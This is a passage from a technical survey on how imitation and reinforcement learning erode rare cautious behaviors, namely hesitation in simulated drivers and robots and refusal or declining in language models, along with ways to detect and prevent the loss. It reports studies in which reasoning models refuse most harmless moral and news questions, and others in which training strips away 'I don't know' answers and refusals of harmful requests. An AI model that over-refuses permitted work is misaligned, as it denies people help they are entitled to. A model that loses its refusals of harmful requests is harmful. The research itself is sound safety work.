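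Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017), in *RAIL*, looked directly at the worst outcomes, using simulated robots instead of cars. Their measure was conditional value at risk (CVaR), which they set to the average cost of the worst 10 percent of runs. If Z is the cost of a run and z₀ is the cost that 90 percent of runs stay below, then:

CVaR = E[Z | Z ≥ z₀]

Suppose one robot has a cost of 10 in every run, while another has a cost of 0 in 95 runs out of 100 and 200 in the other five. Both average 10, but the CVaR is 10 for the first robot and 100 for the second.

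The researchers compared GAIL with the trained policies that had supplied its demonstrations. The table shows the average score in the worst 10 percent of runs, with costs converted to scores so that higher is better:

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | GAIL trained against bad runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| Cheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
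| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

GAIL's worst runs were worse than the demonstrator's on four of the five tasks. Each figure averages only about five runs, the worst of 50. The experiment does not show why the bad runs happened. GAIL may have lost rare movements that prevent a fall, or its movements may just have been clumsy.

The last column shows Santara and colleagues' method, which adds the CVaR to GAIL's objective so that training also aims to improve the worst runs. This helped on every task, and on three of them the worst runs became better than the demonstrator's. During training, the method uses the discriminator's scores to evaluate runs, so it doesn't require the true cost. But this may limit its use for caution. If a driver leaves out a half-second pause and nothing goes wrong, the discriminator will probably not score that run among the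 worst 10 percent, so the method would do little to restore the pause.

### Missing turns and unmeasured yielding

Crash rates can also fall while an imitator loses some of its modes. Igl, Kim and colleagues (2022) found this in *Symphony*, when they tried to make simulated traffic more realistic. During testing, their simulator runs 16 copies of each scene. Every two seconds, a discriminator scores the copies on how human the driving looks, and the simulator deletes the lower-scoring half and duplicates the rest.

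This pruning can eliminate a behavior in one round. Suppose drivers hesitate in four of the 16 copies, and those copies score slightly worse than the others. All four are in the lower half, so the first round deletes them, however small the difference in scores.

To protect variety, the researchers had a separate model choose each car's route at the start and kept it the same in every copy. They measured variety with curvature mismatch (a Jensen-Shannon, or JS, divergence between lane choices) and path error (in the best of 16 attempts), as in the Waymo experiment described earlier. On Waymo's own recordings, the results were:

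| Method | Segments with a collision | Path error (m) | Curvature mismatch (×10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 0.99% | – | – |
| Cloning | 16.65% | 2.16 | 2.82 |
| Cloning with pruning | 1.84% | 2.07 | 5.28 |
| Cloning with pruning and routes | 1.80% | 1.96 | 1.24 |
| MGAIL | 5.34% | 3.95 | 1.88 |
| MGAIL with pruning | 2.97% | 3.80 | 4.14 |
| MGAIL with pruning and routes | 2.40% | 2.73 | 2.35 |

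Pruning cut the cloned cars' collisions by almost 90 percent but nearly doubled their curvature mismatch, because they turned right too rarely. Path error improved slightly despite the shortage of right turns. It can stay low as long as one of the 16 attempts resembles the recording, even if the simulator produces that behavior at the wrong rate.

MGAIL can lose modes even without pruning. Its curvature mismatch was lower than cloning's in the test above but higher in the study's other three tests. With eight simulated cars instead of two, it was 4.14, versus 1.49 for cloning. Igl and colleagues conclude that in this case mode collapse had already happened during MGAIL training. This is some of the best evidence that adversarial imitation loses modes when it learns from real traffic, although the modes are directions of travel.

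Losing a rare behavior would have little effect on such a measure. If a clerk who declines 1 percent of requests stops declining any, the JS divergence is 0.0035, or 3.5 on the table's scale. That is less than the mismatch for cloning with pruning, which missed a behavior as ordinary as a right turn.

Choosing routes in advance helps preserve turns but may not preserve cautious behavior. If two drivers on the same route reach a junction together, one has to give way, but the route doesn't determine which. Pruning could therefore still remove the copies in which a driver yields. The researchers did not measure this and list the rate at which drivers pass or yield as a subject for future work.

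### Cars that stop and never start again

Cloned cars can also stay still when they should move. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, trained policies in the CARLA simulator on recordings of a programmed driver. Some of the cars stopped, for example at a red light, and never started again. The researchers call this the inertia problem and counted it when a car failed to finish its trip and had stood still without using the throttle for at least the last eight seconds.

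The cause is in the recordings, as it is when a brief hesitation becomes a permanent stop. If a car waits at a red light for 30 seconds and the simulator records ten frames per second, about 299 of the 300 frames show no throttle. The policy also receives the car's speed, so it can learn to stay stopped whenever the speed is zero and ignore the traffic light.

The training loss probably made this worse. Codevilla and colleagues used the absolute difference between the policy's action and the demonstrator's, and the median action minimizes that loss. If the policy relies only on speed, the median for a standing car is no throttle, so the car never moves.

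Overlearned stopping therefore fits the same pattern as a lost refusal. In frames where the car is stopped, waiting is common and setting off is rare, and the policy loses the rare action. Whether an action is lost depends on how common it is among situations that give the policy similar inputs, not on whether it is cautious.

The share of trips that failed because of inertia rose as the researchers added recordings, and most of their best results came from 10 hours of driving rather than 100. They suggest that the additional recordings mostly repeated common situations. The cars also reacted better to common vehicle models and colors than to rare ones, so an imitator that can brake may still fail to do so for an unusual hazard.

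Training the policy to predict its own speed from the camera image made cars get stuck less often, though some still did. It helped because it encouraged the policy to use visual clues such as traffic lights. In an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather, it raised the share of successful trips from 66 to 90 percent on empty streets, from 54 to 56 percent in regular traffic and from 13 to 24 percent in dense traffic. *Addressing Limitations of State-Aware Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2023) reports further progress from explicitly training a model to predict whether the car should stop or go, although a few failures remained. In traffic, the movement of other cars could also prompt a stationary car to set off.

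Chance can determine whether an imitator is too reckless or too cautious. Codevilla and colleagues compared two policies with the same design and training data but different random seeds, which set the initial weights and the order of the examples. In dense traffic, one policy often drove into the cars ahead. The other crashed less and completed more trips, but it tended to stop without any hazard and ran out of time more often. A single trained policy is therefore weak evidence about whether a method preserves caution.

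None of these cars learned by adversarial imitation, which might correct excessive stopping. Suppose a human driver stands still in 20 percent of frames and the imitator in 80 percent. If the discriminator's only input is whether the car is moving, the ideal GAIL reward is log(1 + 0.2/0.8), or 0.22, for standing still and log(1 + 0.8/0.2), or 1.61, for moving. This gives the car a strong incentive to set off, and because it trains in a simulator, its training includes the consequences of staying put. The reward corrects how often the car stands still but not when, so learning to stop at red and go at green requires a discriminator whose input also includes the state of the light.

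GAIL policies can still learn similar shortcuts. Kuefler and colleagues left the car's previous action out of the inputs because their policies relied too much on it and too little on information about the road and other cars.

### Simulated traffic in 2026

The highway and city experiments with GAIL date from 2017 to 2022. Since then, Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) report in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, researchers have also begun building traffic models with diffusion, large pretrained models, and learned models of how a whole scene develops. But widely used simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA still typically control other cars with simple rules or replay recordings. So although better methods exist, engineers may still be testing self-driving cars among simulated drivers whose caution is fixed in advance or cannot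 respond to the car being tested.

The survey's requirements for simulated traffic include stable behavior over long runs, consistent interactions between different kinds of drivers, and plausible reactions when a researcher changes the scene. Plausible reactions are especially important for caution, because the obvious test is to add a hazard and check whether the other cars slow down. Replayed cars would fail this test, and a policy that merely brakes at the human rate might fail it too. The *CaFe* experiment showed that a high realism score does not guarantee that cars react for the right reason.

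Some newer models combine learning from data with theories of human attention and risk perception. Such models could make a simulated driver slow down near a hazard even if the recordings contain few examples of drivers doing so. But the caution would come partly from the theory, so it would not show that the model had learned it from people.

In driving, the direct equivalent of deferring is an automated car handing control back to a person. Rahmani and colleagues leave models of these handovers out of their survey, which covers automated cars only while they drive themselves.

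## What has been measured about deferring and declining in language models?

A language model defers when it asks the user a clarifying question, and declines when it refuses a request or answers "I don't know". Both are much easier to count than a driver's hesitation. But researchers have mostly counted them in models trained by supervised fine-tuning or by reinforcement learning with a fixed reward, so the results are only indirect evidence about adversarial imitation.

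### From TextGAIL to adversarial distillation

Wu, Li and Yu (2020), in *TextGAIL*, adapted GAIL to text generation, treating the prompt as the state and the whole text as a single action. Their imitator was GPT-2 with 117 million parameters, tiny by current standards. The discriminator receives a human text and a generated text for the same prompt and estimates which one a human wrote.

Adversarial text generators before TextGAIL had usually done worse than ordinary supervised training, which is behavior cloning applied to text. TextGAIL beat cloning on both quality and variety in two tasks that supplied a prompt. The share of distinct word pairs rose from 8.7 percent with cloning to 10.0 percent with TextGAIL when the models wrote sentences from three given words, and from 41.1 to 46.8 percent when they wrote story endings.

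Adversarial training therefore doesn't always reduce variety, but human examples may partly explain this result. At the start of training, 30 percent of the texts used to update the imitator were written by humans and given a fixed high reward, which works much like cloning. These let the imitator learn from texts it would never have produced itself. Without them, the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts human text) was 133 instead of 15. The tasks were writing captions, news, sentences and story endings, which give a writer no reason to decline.

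A newer method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), comes from Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025) in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. Distillation trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". Here the teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the researchers had its written answers but not its probabilities. GAD works as follows:

1. The student trains on the teacher's answers to about 200,000 prompts by cloning, while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart.
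2. The student then writes eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator D gives each whole answer a score. Its loss is −log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where σ converts any number to one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the teacher's answers outscore the student's.
3. The student receives its scores as rewards and updates through GRPO, which compares the answers within each group of eight.

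Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that the ideal score for an answer is log(P/Q) plus a constant that depends on the prompt, where P and Q are the teacher's and student's probabilities of giving that answer. If the teacher declines 1 request in 100 and the student 1 in 10,000, declining scores about 4.6 more than answering. As in GAIL, the incentive for a behavior grows as it becomes rarer in the student relative to the teacher.

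GRPO weakens this incentive. It subtracts the group's average score and divides by the group's standard deviation, and no answer in a group of eight can be more than about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Beyond that point, a higher score for declining makes no difference. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, 99.9 percent of groups would also contain no decline to reward. (GAD scores only complete answers, so it at least avoids GAIL's bias toward longer runs.)

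### Did GAD's students keep the teacher's refusals?

Ye and colleagues tested for mode-seeking only on toy data. The teacher's distribution over ten outcomes had several peaks, but the student could form only a single bell curve. Cloning spread the student's probability over all the outcomes, while GAD concentrated it on modes the student could reach. Ye and colleagues consider this concentration an advantage, because a small model can't copy everything a large one does.

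Like the racing driver example, this test shows only how an imitator compromises when it can't match its demonstrator. A language model can give many kinds of answers to one prompt, and the study did not measure which kinds its full-size student models kept.

The GAD evaluation did not measure refusals or expressions of doubt either. GPT-4o rated the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, GAD beat cloning in every test, and the largest student scored 52.1 on the main test, slightly above the teacher's 51.7.

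A refusal would probably score badly on those criteria, even when it was the right response. The researchers also saved versions of each student during training and kept the highest-rated one whose answers weren't too long. This could favor versions that had stopped refusing, although nothing in the results shows that it did.

On the main test, the largest GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 329 for the teacher and 319 for the cloned student. Since GAD left such a visible mismatch with the teacher, its high ratings are weak evidence that it copied something as uncommon as a refusal.

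Ma and colleagues identified a weakness in GAD that resembles mode dropping in the discriminator. When a kind of answer is missing from the student's latest output, the discriminator stops training on it, even though the student may produce it again. Their method keeps 4,096 earlier teacher-student comparisons and fills half of each discriminator batch with them. This raised average ratings by 1.0 to 2.0 points over GAD across two students and three AI judges.

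The stored comparisons are meant to keep bad answers from returning, and one illustration treats an unhelpful refusal as a bad answer. But they could also slow the recovery of a good refusal that is disappearing. Suppose the student recently declined 1 request in 100, as the teacher does, but now declines 1 in 10,000. The mixture of old and new answers contains about 1 decline in 200, so the ideal score advantage for declining is 0.7 instead of 4.6. The effect would be brief, because the store covers only about 16 training steps.

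Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, drop the discriminator. They pair each of the teacher's answers with the one the student gave before training, and train the student to prefer the teacher's. SODA matched or beat the best competing method in 15 of 16 comparisons and trained ten times faster than GAD. Chen and colleagues call part of its effect "mode pruning", because it suppresses the student's earlier behaviors. If the student used to refuse a request that the teacher answered, training targets that refusal too.

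Other researchers use adversarial imitation to teach reasoning. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains a critic to pick the expert's answer from a pair, and reports gains in accuracy on math problems and win rates for poems. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) uses a similar game as its only source of reward. According to *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a discriminator that only separates expert text from model text tends to learn style instead of the quality of the reasoning. An imitator trained against such a discriminator might copy an expert's cautious phrases without declining when the expert would.

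### Imitating reluctant users

In these studies the demonstrator is usually another model or a set of reference answers. Simulated users are closer to the original idea of imitating a person. In *DIAL*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated user on real conversations with a mental health chatbot. Those conversations include rare events such as expressions of crisis and resistance to engaging.

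DIAL first trains a user simulator by cloning. After each of the simulated user's messages, a discriminator estimates how likely the session is to be real. DIAL finds the two messages that most reduced this estimate, samples eight alternatives for each, and trains the simulator to prefer the most realistic one. Three rounds of this restored vocabulary variety that cloning had reduced.

Zhu and colleagues report that their simulator reproduces negative and resistant behavior that language models without this training don't show. A user who resists engaging is the closest any of these adversarial experiments comes to a person declining. But the researchers credit cloning and adversarial training together, so the result doesn't show whether the discriminator preserved the resistance or cloning had already taught it.

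Two projects also reward simulated users for being hard to tell from real ones. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model acts as the judge. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) instead keeps retraining a discriminator, so that the simulator can't exploit its flaws for long. That discriminator receives the user's messages and the intended task, and in every real conversation in its training data, the user carries out the whole task. A simulated user who gave up halfway would therefore look fake to the discriminator, although real people do sometimes give up.

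### Do models check their understanding as often as people do?

*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (2023) compares how often people and language models use "grounding acts", which include asking clarifying or follow-up questions. In emotional support conversations, OpenAI's models generally used fewer of these acts than people did. The models also used them at different points, and their agreement with people was below 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

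The exception was an instruction-following version of GPT-3.5, which asked follow-up questions at a rate of 29.5 percent, against 27.9 percent for people, and agreed fairly well with people about when to ask them. Although its training procedure was older, it came closer to people than newer models did. The researchers suspected that the data used for supervised fine-tuning and preference training caused the gap.

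None of these models learned by adversarial imitation, and all of them are several generations old. But people asked follow-up questions more than a quarter of the time, so the models' shortfall can't be due to the behavior being rare.

### Declining after reinforcement fine-tuning

The clearest measurements of declining before and after training come from Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*. They trained four small open models released in 2024 on competition math with PPO, a reinforcement learning method. A correct answer earned a reward of 1, and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earned 0. Every prompt included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

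After training, every model declined fewer questions on every test of questions with no answer, such as math problems with a key fact removed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, declined 30 percent of one set of unanswerable math problems before training and 8 percent afterward.

The researchers repeated the training after replacing 10 percent of the problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a reward. The table shows how often each trained model declined:

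| Model | Unanswerable math, ordinary training | Unanswerable math, with 10% unanswerable problems | Unanswerable factual questions, ordinary training | Unanswerable factual questions, with 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 81% | 1% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 85% | 9% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 79% | 1% | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 4% | 16% | 35% |

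Three of the four models learned to decline, and the behavior carried over from math to factual questions. Accuracy on answerable problems mostly fell by 5 percentage points or less, but it fell by 10 points on one small set of competition problems.

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench* and found a similar loss on a wider range of questions, including ones with false premises, outdated information or missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning made models 24 percent worse at declining on average, even in math and science, and making models larger helped little.

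Models that fail to decline may still recognize when they should. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but often fail to act on it.

### Do rewards remove refusals, or does rarity?

The reward used in ordinary reinforcement fine-tuning is a more obvious explanation for these losses than mode dropping. "I don't know" never earns any reward, while even a wild guess has some chance of earning 1, so training teaches the model to guess, however common refusals were at the start. Song and colleagues attribute the losses to this reward, and their results support that explanation.

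But rarity also mattered once refusals earned a reward. The researchers varied the share of unanswerable problems and averaged the refusal rates over their tests. When 1 percent of the problems were unanswerable, the models declined about as rarely as when none were. With 10 percent, Qwen2.5-7B declined about 80 percent of the time. Each correct refusal earned the same reward in both cases, and only the number of opportunities to refuse correctly changed.

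A short calculation shows why 1 percent may be too little. Suppose a model solves half of the answerable problems it attempts, and thinks there is a probability q that the current problem is unanswerable. Declining earns q on average, and answering earns 0.5 × (1 − q), so declining is better only if q is above one third. The starting value of q is the share of unanswerable problems in training:

| Unanswerable problems in training | Starting odds that a problem is unanswerable | How much the odds must rise before declining pays |
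|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | About 50-fold |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 4.5-fold |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | Not at all |

If only 1 percent of problems are unanswerable, a model needs very strong evidence that something is missing before it declines. At 50 percent, a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of problem apart would do best to decline everything. Consistent with this pattern, measured accuracy on answerable problems fell as the unanswerable share rose from 0 to 50 percent, from about 55 to 45 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36 to 25 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although unnecessary refusals may not explain the whole drop.

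The smallest model learned to decline only when 30 percent of the problems in its training data were unanswerable. After ordinary training it almost never declined a math problem, so it may have had few refusals to learn from. An adversarial imitator has the same difficulty with actions it has stopped trying.

Models can also lose refusals without being rewarded for answering. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that ordinary distillation on harmless tasks makes student models more likely to comply with harmful requests. The format of the training prompts made this worse. The training used no discriminator, and the students could already refuse before it began. Practice at answering harmless requests apparently weakened their tendency to refuse harmful ones.

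For adversarial imitation, the evidence about rarity is more relevant than the evidence about rewards for answering. A good discriminator rewards neglected refusals, so the imitator is more like the model trained with 1 percent unanswerable problems than like a model that gets no reward for declining. The model trained with 1 percent had the right reward but too few chances to learn from it. Some engineers add a reward for task success to the discriminator's reward to make an imitator more capable, and then both rarity and the reward for answering are problems.

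### Why a KL penalty may not protect refusals

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The penalty is the reverse KL divergence between the two, multiplied by a weight β. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the policy that maximizes the reward minus this penalty:

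π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/β) / Z

Here π₀ is the reference model, r(a) is the reward for action a, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the exponential is never zero, any action the reference model might take keeps some probability. The paper concludes that the policy cannot collapse.

This is true only if collapse means a probability of exactly zero. Suppose the reference model declines 1 percent of requests, and the reward for declining is 0.01 lower than for answering. With β at 0.1, the best policy declines 0.9 percent, nearly the same as the reference model. With β at 0.001, the best policy declines about 1 request in 2.2 million, so a policy that optimizes its objective perfectly can still lose the behavior for practical purposes.

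GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues claim the opposite in the title of a 2026 conference paper, "KL-regularized reinforcement learning is designed to mode collapse", which is cited in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). The formula supports this claim when β is small compared with the differences in reward. But if two actions earn exactly the same reward, the formula keeps them in the same proportion as in the reference model. A refusal that made up 1 percent of responses would then stay at 1 percent, even if the demonstrator refused more often.

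Researchers disagree about what causes the collapse seen in practice. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers reduces the variety of a model's solutions, and attributes this to the reverse KL divergence. Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to maximizing expected reward. They argue that the KL penalty only works against this effect, and needs careful tuning to do so.

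GAD has a KL penalty with β = 0.001, but the formula doesn't apply to it exactly because GRPO rescales the scores. The larger difference is that GAD's reward for refusals rises as they become rarer. This should stop the decline before refusals fall to one in millions, if the student still produces some to score.

### When models refuse too often

Training can also make models refuse far too often. Safety training that rewards refusing harmful requests may teach a model to refuse harmless ones that look similar, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measured a large increase in refusals after training that wasn't meant to affect them.

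A study compared reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. One group of reasoning models had learned to reason by supervised fine-tuning on worked examples. When asked whether the behavior in short everyday scenarios was wrong, these models refused 82.7 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent for the original models. Correct answers fell from 59.1 to 25.7 percent. The reasoning models also refused about three quarters of questions about the news, including questions about events from before their training data ended.

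Models trained with GRPO refused more ordinary moral questions than the original models did, but fewer questions about events after their training data ended, where declining would often have been right. Safety scores on prompts designed to elicit harmful responses fell from 80 to 20 percent among models distilled from stronger reasoning models.

One refusal that started at 0.5 percent became the most common response, so rarity alone doesn't determine whether a refusal disappears. None of these models had a discriminator, which would probably have corrected the excess refusals. If the original model were the demonstrator, an ideal GAIL discriminator would give a reward of 0.006 for refusing a moral question and 1.9 for answering it. The imitator would also produce many responses of both kinds in every batch, so it could learn from the difference immediately.

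## How can the loss be detected and prevented?

An imitator that never declines still behaves normally in most runs, so ordinary testing can easily miss the loss. Testers can find it much faster if they know which situations call for caution.

### How many runs does a test need?

Suppose each run is one request, and the clerk declines 1 request in 100. If the imitator did the same, the probability of 299 ordinary runs without a decline would be:

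0.99^299 = 0.0495

A tester who sees no declines in 299 runs can conclude with 95 percent confidence that the imitator declines less often than the clerk.

Now suppose the tester uses only suspicious requests, and the clerk declines 80 percent of those. If the imitator did the same, the probability of two trials without a decline would be:

0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04

Two trials are therefore enough, instead of 299.

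A partial loss takes longer to find. An imitator that declines half as often as it should would decline about 10 requests in 2,000 ordinary runs, instead of 20. A tester who treats 12 or fewer declines as a sign of loss would catch this imitator 79 percent of the time and raise a false alarm about a faithful one 4 percent of the time. Testing with ten suspicious requests works slightly better. Treating five or fewer declines as a sign of loss would then catch the faulty imitator 83 percent of the time, with a false alarm rate of 3 percent.

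However, the tester has to know the trigger states. The tester can start with recorded declines, giving the imitator the requests that the clerk declined. This works only if the imitator can observe what the clerk reacted to. Otherwise, even a perfect imitator would decline only 1 percent of those requests.

The test also needs some ordinary requests, because an imitator that declined everything would pass a test made up entirely of suspicious ones.

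If a policy computes a probability for each action, testers can look up the probability of declining each request without sampling, which makes a rate of 1 in 10,000 as easy to see as a rate of 1 in 100. Diffusion policies and GANs don't provide these probabilities directly, so testers usually judge them by their samples.

### Measuring coverage separately from quality

Some measures show how much of the real data a model covers, separately from how realistic its output is. Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, proposed a popular pair for image generators, called density (for realism) and coverage (for variety). Coverage works as follows:

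1. A neural network turns every real and generated sample into a list of numbers, which places similar samples close together.
2. A program draws a sphere around each real sample, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest real neighbor.
3. Coverage is the share of these spheres that contain at least one generated sample.

Recall, an older measure, counts the real samples that fall inside spheres around the generated samples. A few strange outputs can make recall too high, because their neighbors are far away and so their spheres are huge.

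Naeem and colleagues compared recall and coverage on data with ten clusters, gradually shifting the generated samples into one of them. Recall did not reflect the loss of variety until that cluster held 90 percent of the samples, while coverage fell steadily. A perfect model's expected coverage is also known. It is about 1 − 1/2^k, where k is the number of nearest neighbors used, which gives 0.969 for k = 5.

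Even so, the overall score barely reacts when a rare behavior disappears. Suppose a tester compares 10,000 of the clerk's decisions, including 100 declines, with 10,000 of the imitator's. If declines form their own cluster, the formula that Naeem and colleagues derived for expected coverage gives these values:

| Imitator's rate of declining | Overall coverage | Coverage of the clerk's declines | Clerk's declines that could have their own match |
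|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.969 | 0.97 | Up to 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.964 | 0.39 | Up to 10% |
| Never | 0.960 | 0 | 0% |

Calculating coverage separately for the declines makes the loss obvious, but someone has to label the declines first. Even then, an imitator that declines a tenth as often as it should still covers 39 percent of the clerk's declines, because one generated decline can fall inside the spheres around many of the clerk's.

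The last column shows a stricter approach. *CADMA* (2026) pairs each real sample with at most one generated sample and finds the largest possible number of pairs. In tests with known answers, the resulting coverage score had an average error of 0.027, compared with 0.209 for ordinary coverage. The method's separate "mode dropping" score counts only real samples that have a generated sample nearby but no partner. If the imitator never declined, the clerk's declines would lower the coverage score but would not count toward the mode dropping score.

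Small datasets can also make the loss harder to detect. If the recordings contain only four declines, the fifth-nearest neighbor of each is an ordinary request. The sphere around each decline then extends into ordinary behavior, so an imitator that never declines may appear to cover the declines.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested widely used measures of realism and variety on simple artificial data, including data with nine of ten clusters removed. Every measure failed many of the tests. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) proposes revised measures in response, and its coverage score had an average error of 0.035 in the tests reported in *CADMA*. Because an absolute score is hard to trust, testers should also score a second set of human recordings and compare the imitator's score with that.

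The results also depend on the network that turns samples into numbers. When Naeem and colleagues evaluated generated recordings of spoken digits, coverage was 0.020 with a network trained on photographs and 0.653 with an untrained one. *Establishing a Unified Evaluation Framework for Human Motion Generation* (2024) discusses the same measures for human movement, which is closer to imitation learning. To detect a loss of hesitation, the network would have to produce noticeably different numbers for a walk with a short pause and a walk without one.

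### The birthday test

Arora and Zhang designed their test for duplicates because GANs provide no measure of how well they fit the data. The test is named after the birthday paradox, the fact that two people in a group of only 23 are more likely than not to share a birthday. If a generator can produce N equally likely items, the probability that a batch of s items contains a duplicate is about 1 − exp(−s²/2N). This reaches 50 percent when s is about 1.2√N.

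In practice, a program picks the 20 most similar pairs in a batch, and a person checks whether any are duplicates. If batches of a certain size often contain duplicates, the square of that size is a rough upper limit on the number of different items the generator can produce. The main exception is a generator that produces one item very often. If it made the same image 10 percent of the time, duplicates would be likely in a batch of 20, however varied the rest of its output was.

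The tester should start every run of the imitator from the same state, since different surroundings would make identical behavior look different. The tester should also apply this test to the demonstrations, because human runs can be nearly identical too, as on an empty road.

The birthday test does not show which behavior is missing. It could also miss a small loss, because an imitator that lost 1 percent of its possible behaviors would reduce the batch size needed to find a duplicate by only 0.5 percent. The test is more useful when applied only within trigger states. If batches of ten refusals often contained a near-duplicate, the imitator would probably have no more than about 100 ways to refuse, even if it refused at the right rate.

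### Giving rare recordings more weight

The simplest way to protect a rare behavior is oversampling, which gives its recordings more weight in training. If each recorded decline counts ten times, the share of declines in the training data becomes:

(10 × 0.01) / (10 × 0.01 + 0.99) = 0.092

The Jensen-Shannon penalty for never declining then rises from 0.0035 to 0.033.

Weighting demonstrations of declining more heavily helps behavior cloning much more than it helps GAIL. Suppose the imitator now declines only 1 in 10,000 requests. Tenfold weighting increases the cloning update toward declining from 0.0099 to 0.092. It also raises GAIL's reward for declining from 4.6 to 6.8, but the adversarial update grows only from 0.0004 to 0.0006 because the imitator still declines so rarely. For GAIL, engineers should therefore apply the weighting early, while the imitator still declines fairly often.

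Oversampling also distorts how often the imitator declines requests. An imitator that matched the weighted data exactly would decline 9.2 percent of requests, about nine times the true rate. If the policy outputs probabilities, engineers can divide the odds of declining by ten after training, which brings the rate back to 1 percent.

They have to make this correction in every state, because the distortion depends on how well the imitator recognizes suspicious requests. If the clerk declines 80 percent of a recognizable group, weighting raises the rate to 98 percent. For the earlier requests with an unreliable warning sign, weighting raises it from 13.5 to 61 percent. The correction also assumes that the imitator learned the weighted rates. If adversarial training reached only 3 percent instead of 9.2, dividing the odds by ten would leave 0.3 percent.

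The closest evidence comes from Song, Shi and Zhao's experiments, in which most of the language models learned to decline when 10 percent of the training problems were unanswerable, but not when only 1 percent were. However, the researchers used many different unanswerable problems. Repeating two recorded refusals ten times each still provides examples of only two situations.

### Adding a cloning term

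Engineers can also add the behavior cloning loss, multiplied by a weight w, to the adversarial loss. The imitator then learns from the clerk's declines even when it produces none itself. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a cloning term with w = 0.1 adds about 0.001 to the update for declining, more than twice what the discriminator contributes.

This can stop a behavior from vanishing when something else in training discourages it. Suppose another part of the reward gives declining 1 point less than proceeding. If the imitator declines at rate q, this penalty lowers the logit for declining by about q per update, while cloning raises it by w × (0.01 − q). Ignoring the discriminator, the two effects balance when the imitator declines about 1 request in 200 if w = 1, or 1 in 1,100 if w = 0.1. Declining becomes too rare, but it survives because the penalty lowers the logit less as q falls.

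Adding a behavior cloning term to MGAIL reduced collisions in the Waymo planner tests, but Bronstein and colleagues did not count how often the planner still produced any rare behavior.

A cloning term requires recordings of the demonstrator's actions, which many motion-imitation datasets lack. It also tends to blend modes if the policy's action distribution can have only one peak.

### Changing the loss and showing the discriminator more steps

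A discriminator that scores one moment at a time cannot distinguish a brief pause from a permanent stop. *Learning Agile Skills via Adversarial Imitation of Rough Partial Demonstrations* (Li, Vlastelica and colleagues, 2022) gives the discriminator several consecutive observations and uses a Wasserstein loss, which InfoGAIL also used. The aim is to prevent a form of mode collapse in which a robot repeats only the part of a movement that earns a high reward.

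A person carried a small four-legged robot through four movements, and the researchers recorded how its body moved but not its joints. The robot then had to learn the movements itself. The comparison was with a least-squares loss, which trains the discriminator to output 1 for demonstrations and −1 for imitations. The table shows the distance from the demonstrated movement, so lower is better:

| Movement | Wasserstein | Least squares | Standing still |
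|---|---|---|---|
| Leap | 132 | 155 | 216 |
| Wave | 247 | 231 | 460 |
| Stand up | 351 | 678 | 494 |
| Backflip | 477 | 814 | 878 |

The Wasserstein version learned all four movements, while the least-squares version failed on the two hardest. This is probably because the Wasserstein critic can still rank attempts when it easily distinguishes all of them from the demonstrations.

There is weaker evidence that showing the discriminator more steps helps. The researchers compared windows of two, four and eight observations on a standing-up task. With demonstrations from a trained policy, longer windows tended to speed up learning and slightly improve the task reward. With the hand-carried demonstrations, longer windows showed no clear benefit and sometimes made the robot fail. The researchers did not count modes, and each policy had only one movement to learn.

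Longer windows would help a little with short pauses. If the driver hesitates for five frames in one of ten one-minute runs, the pause affects 0.08 percent of the discriminator's inputs when each input is a single frame. With eight-frame windows, it affects 0.2 percent, because 12 windows contain at least part of it. But the longest window in the robot experiments, 16 observations at 50 per second, lasted only about a third of a second, which is too short to contain a whole half-second pause.

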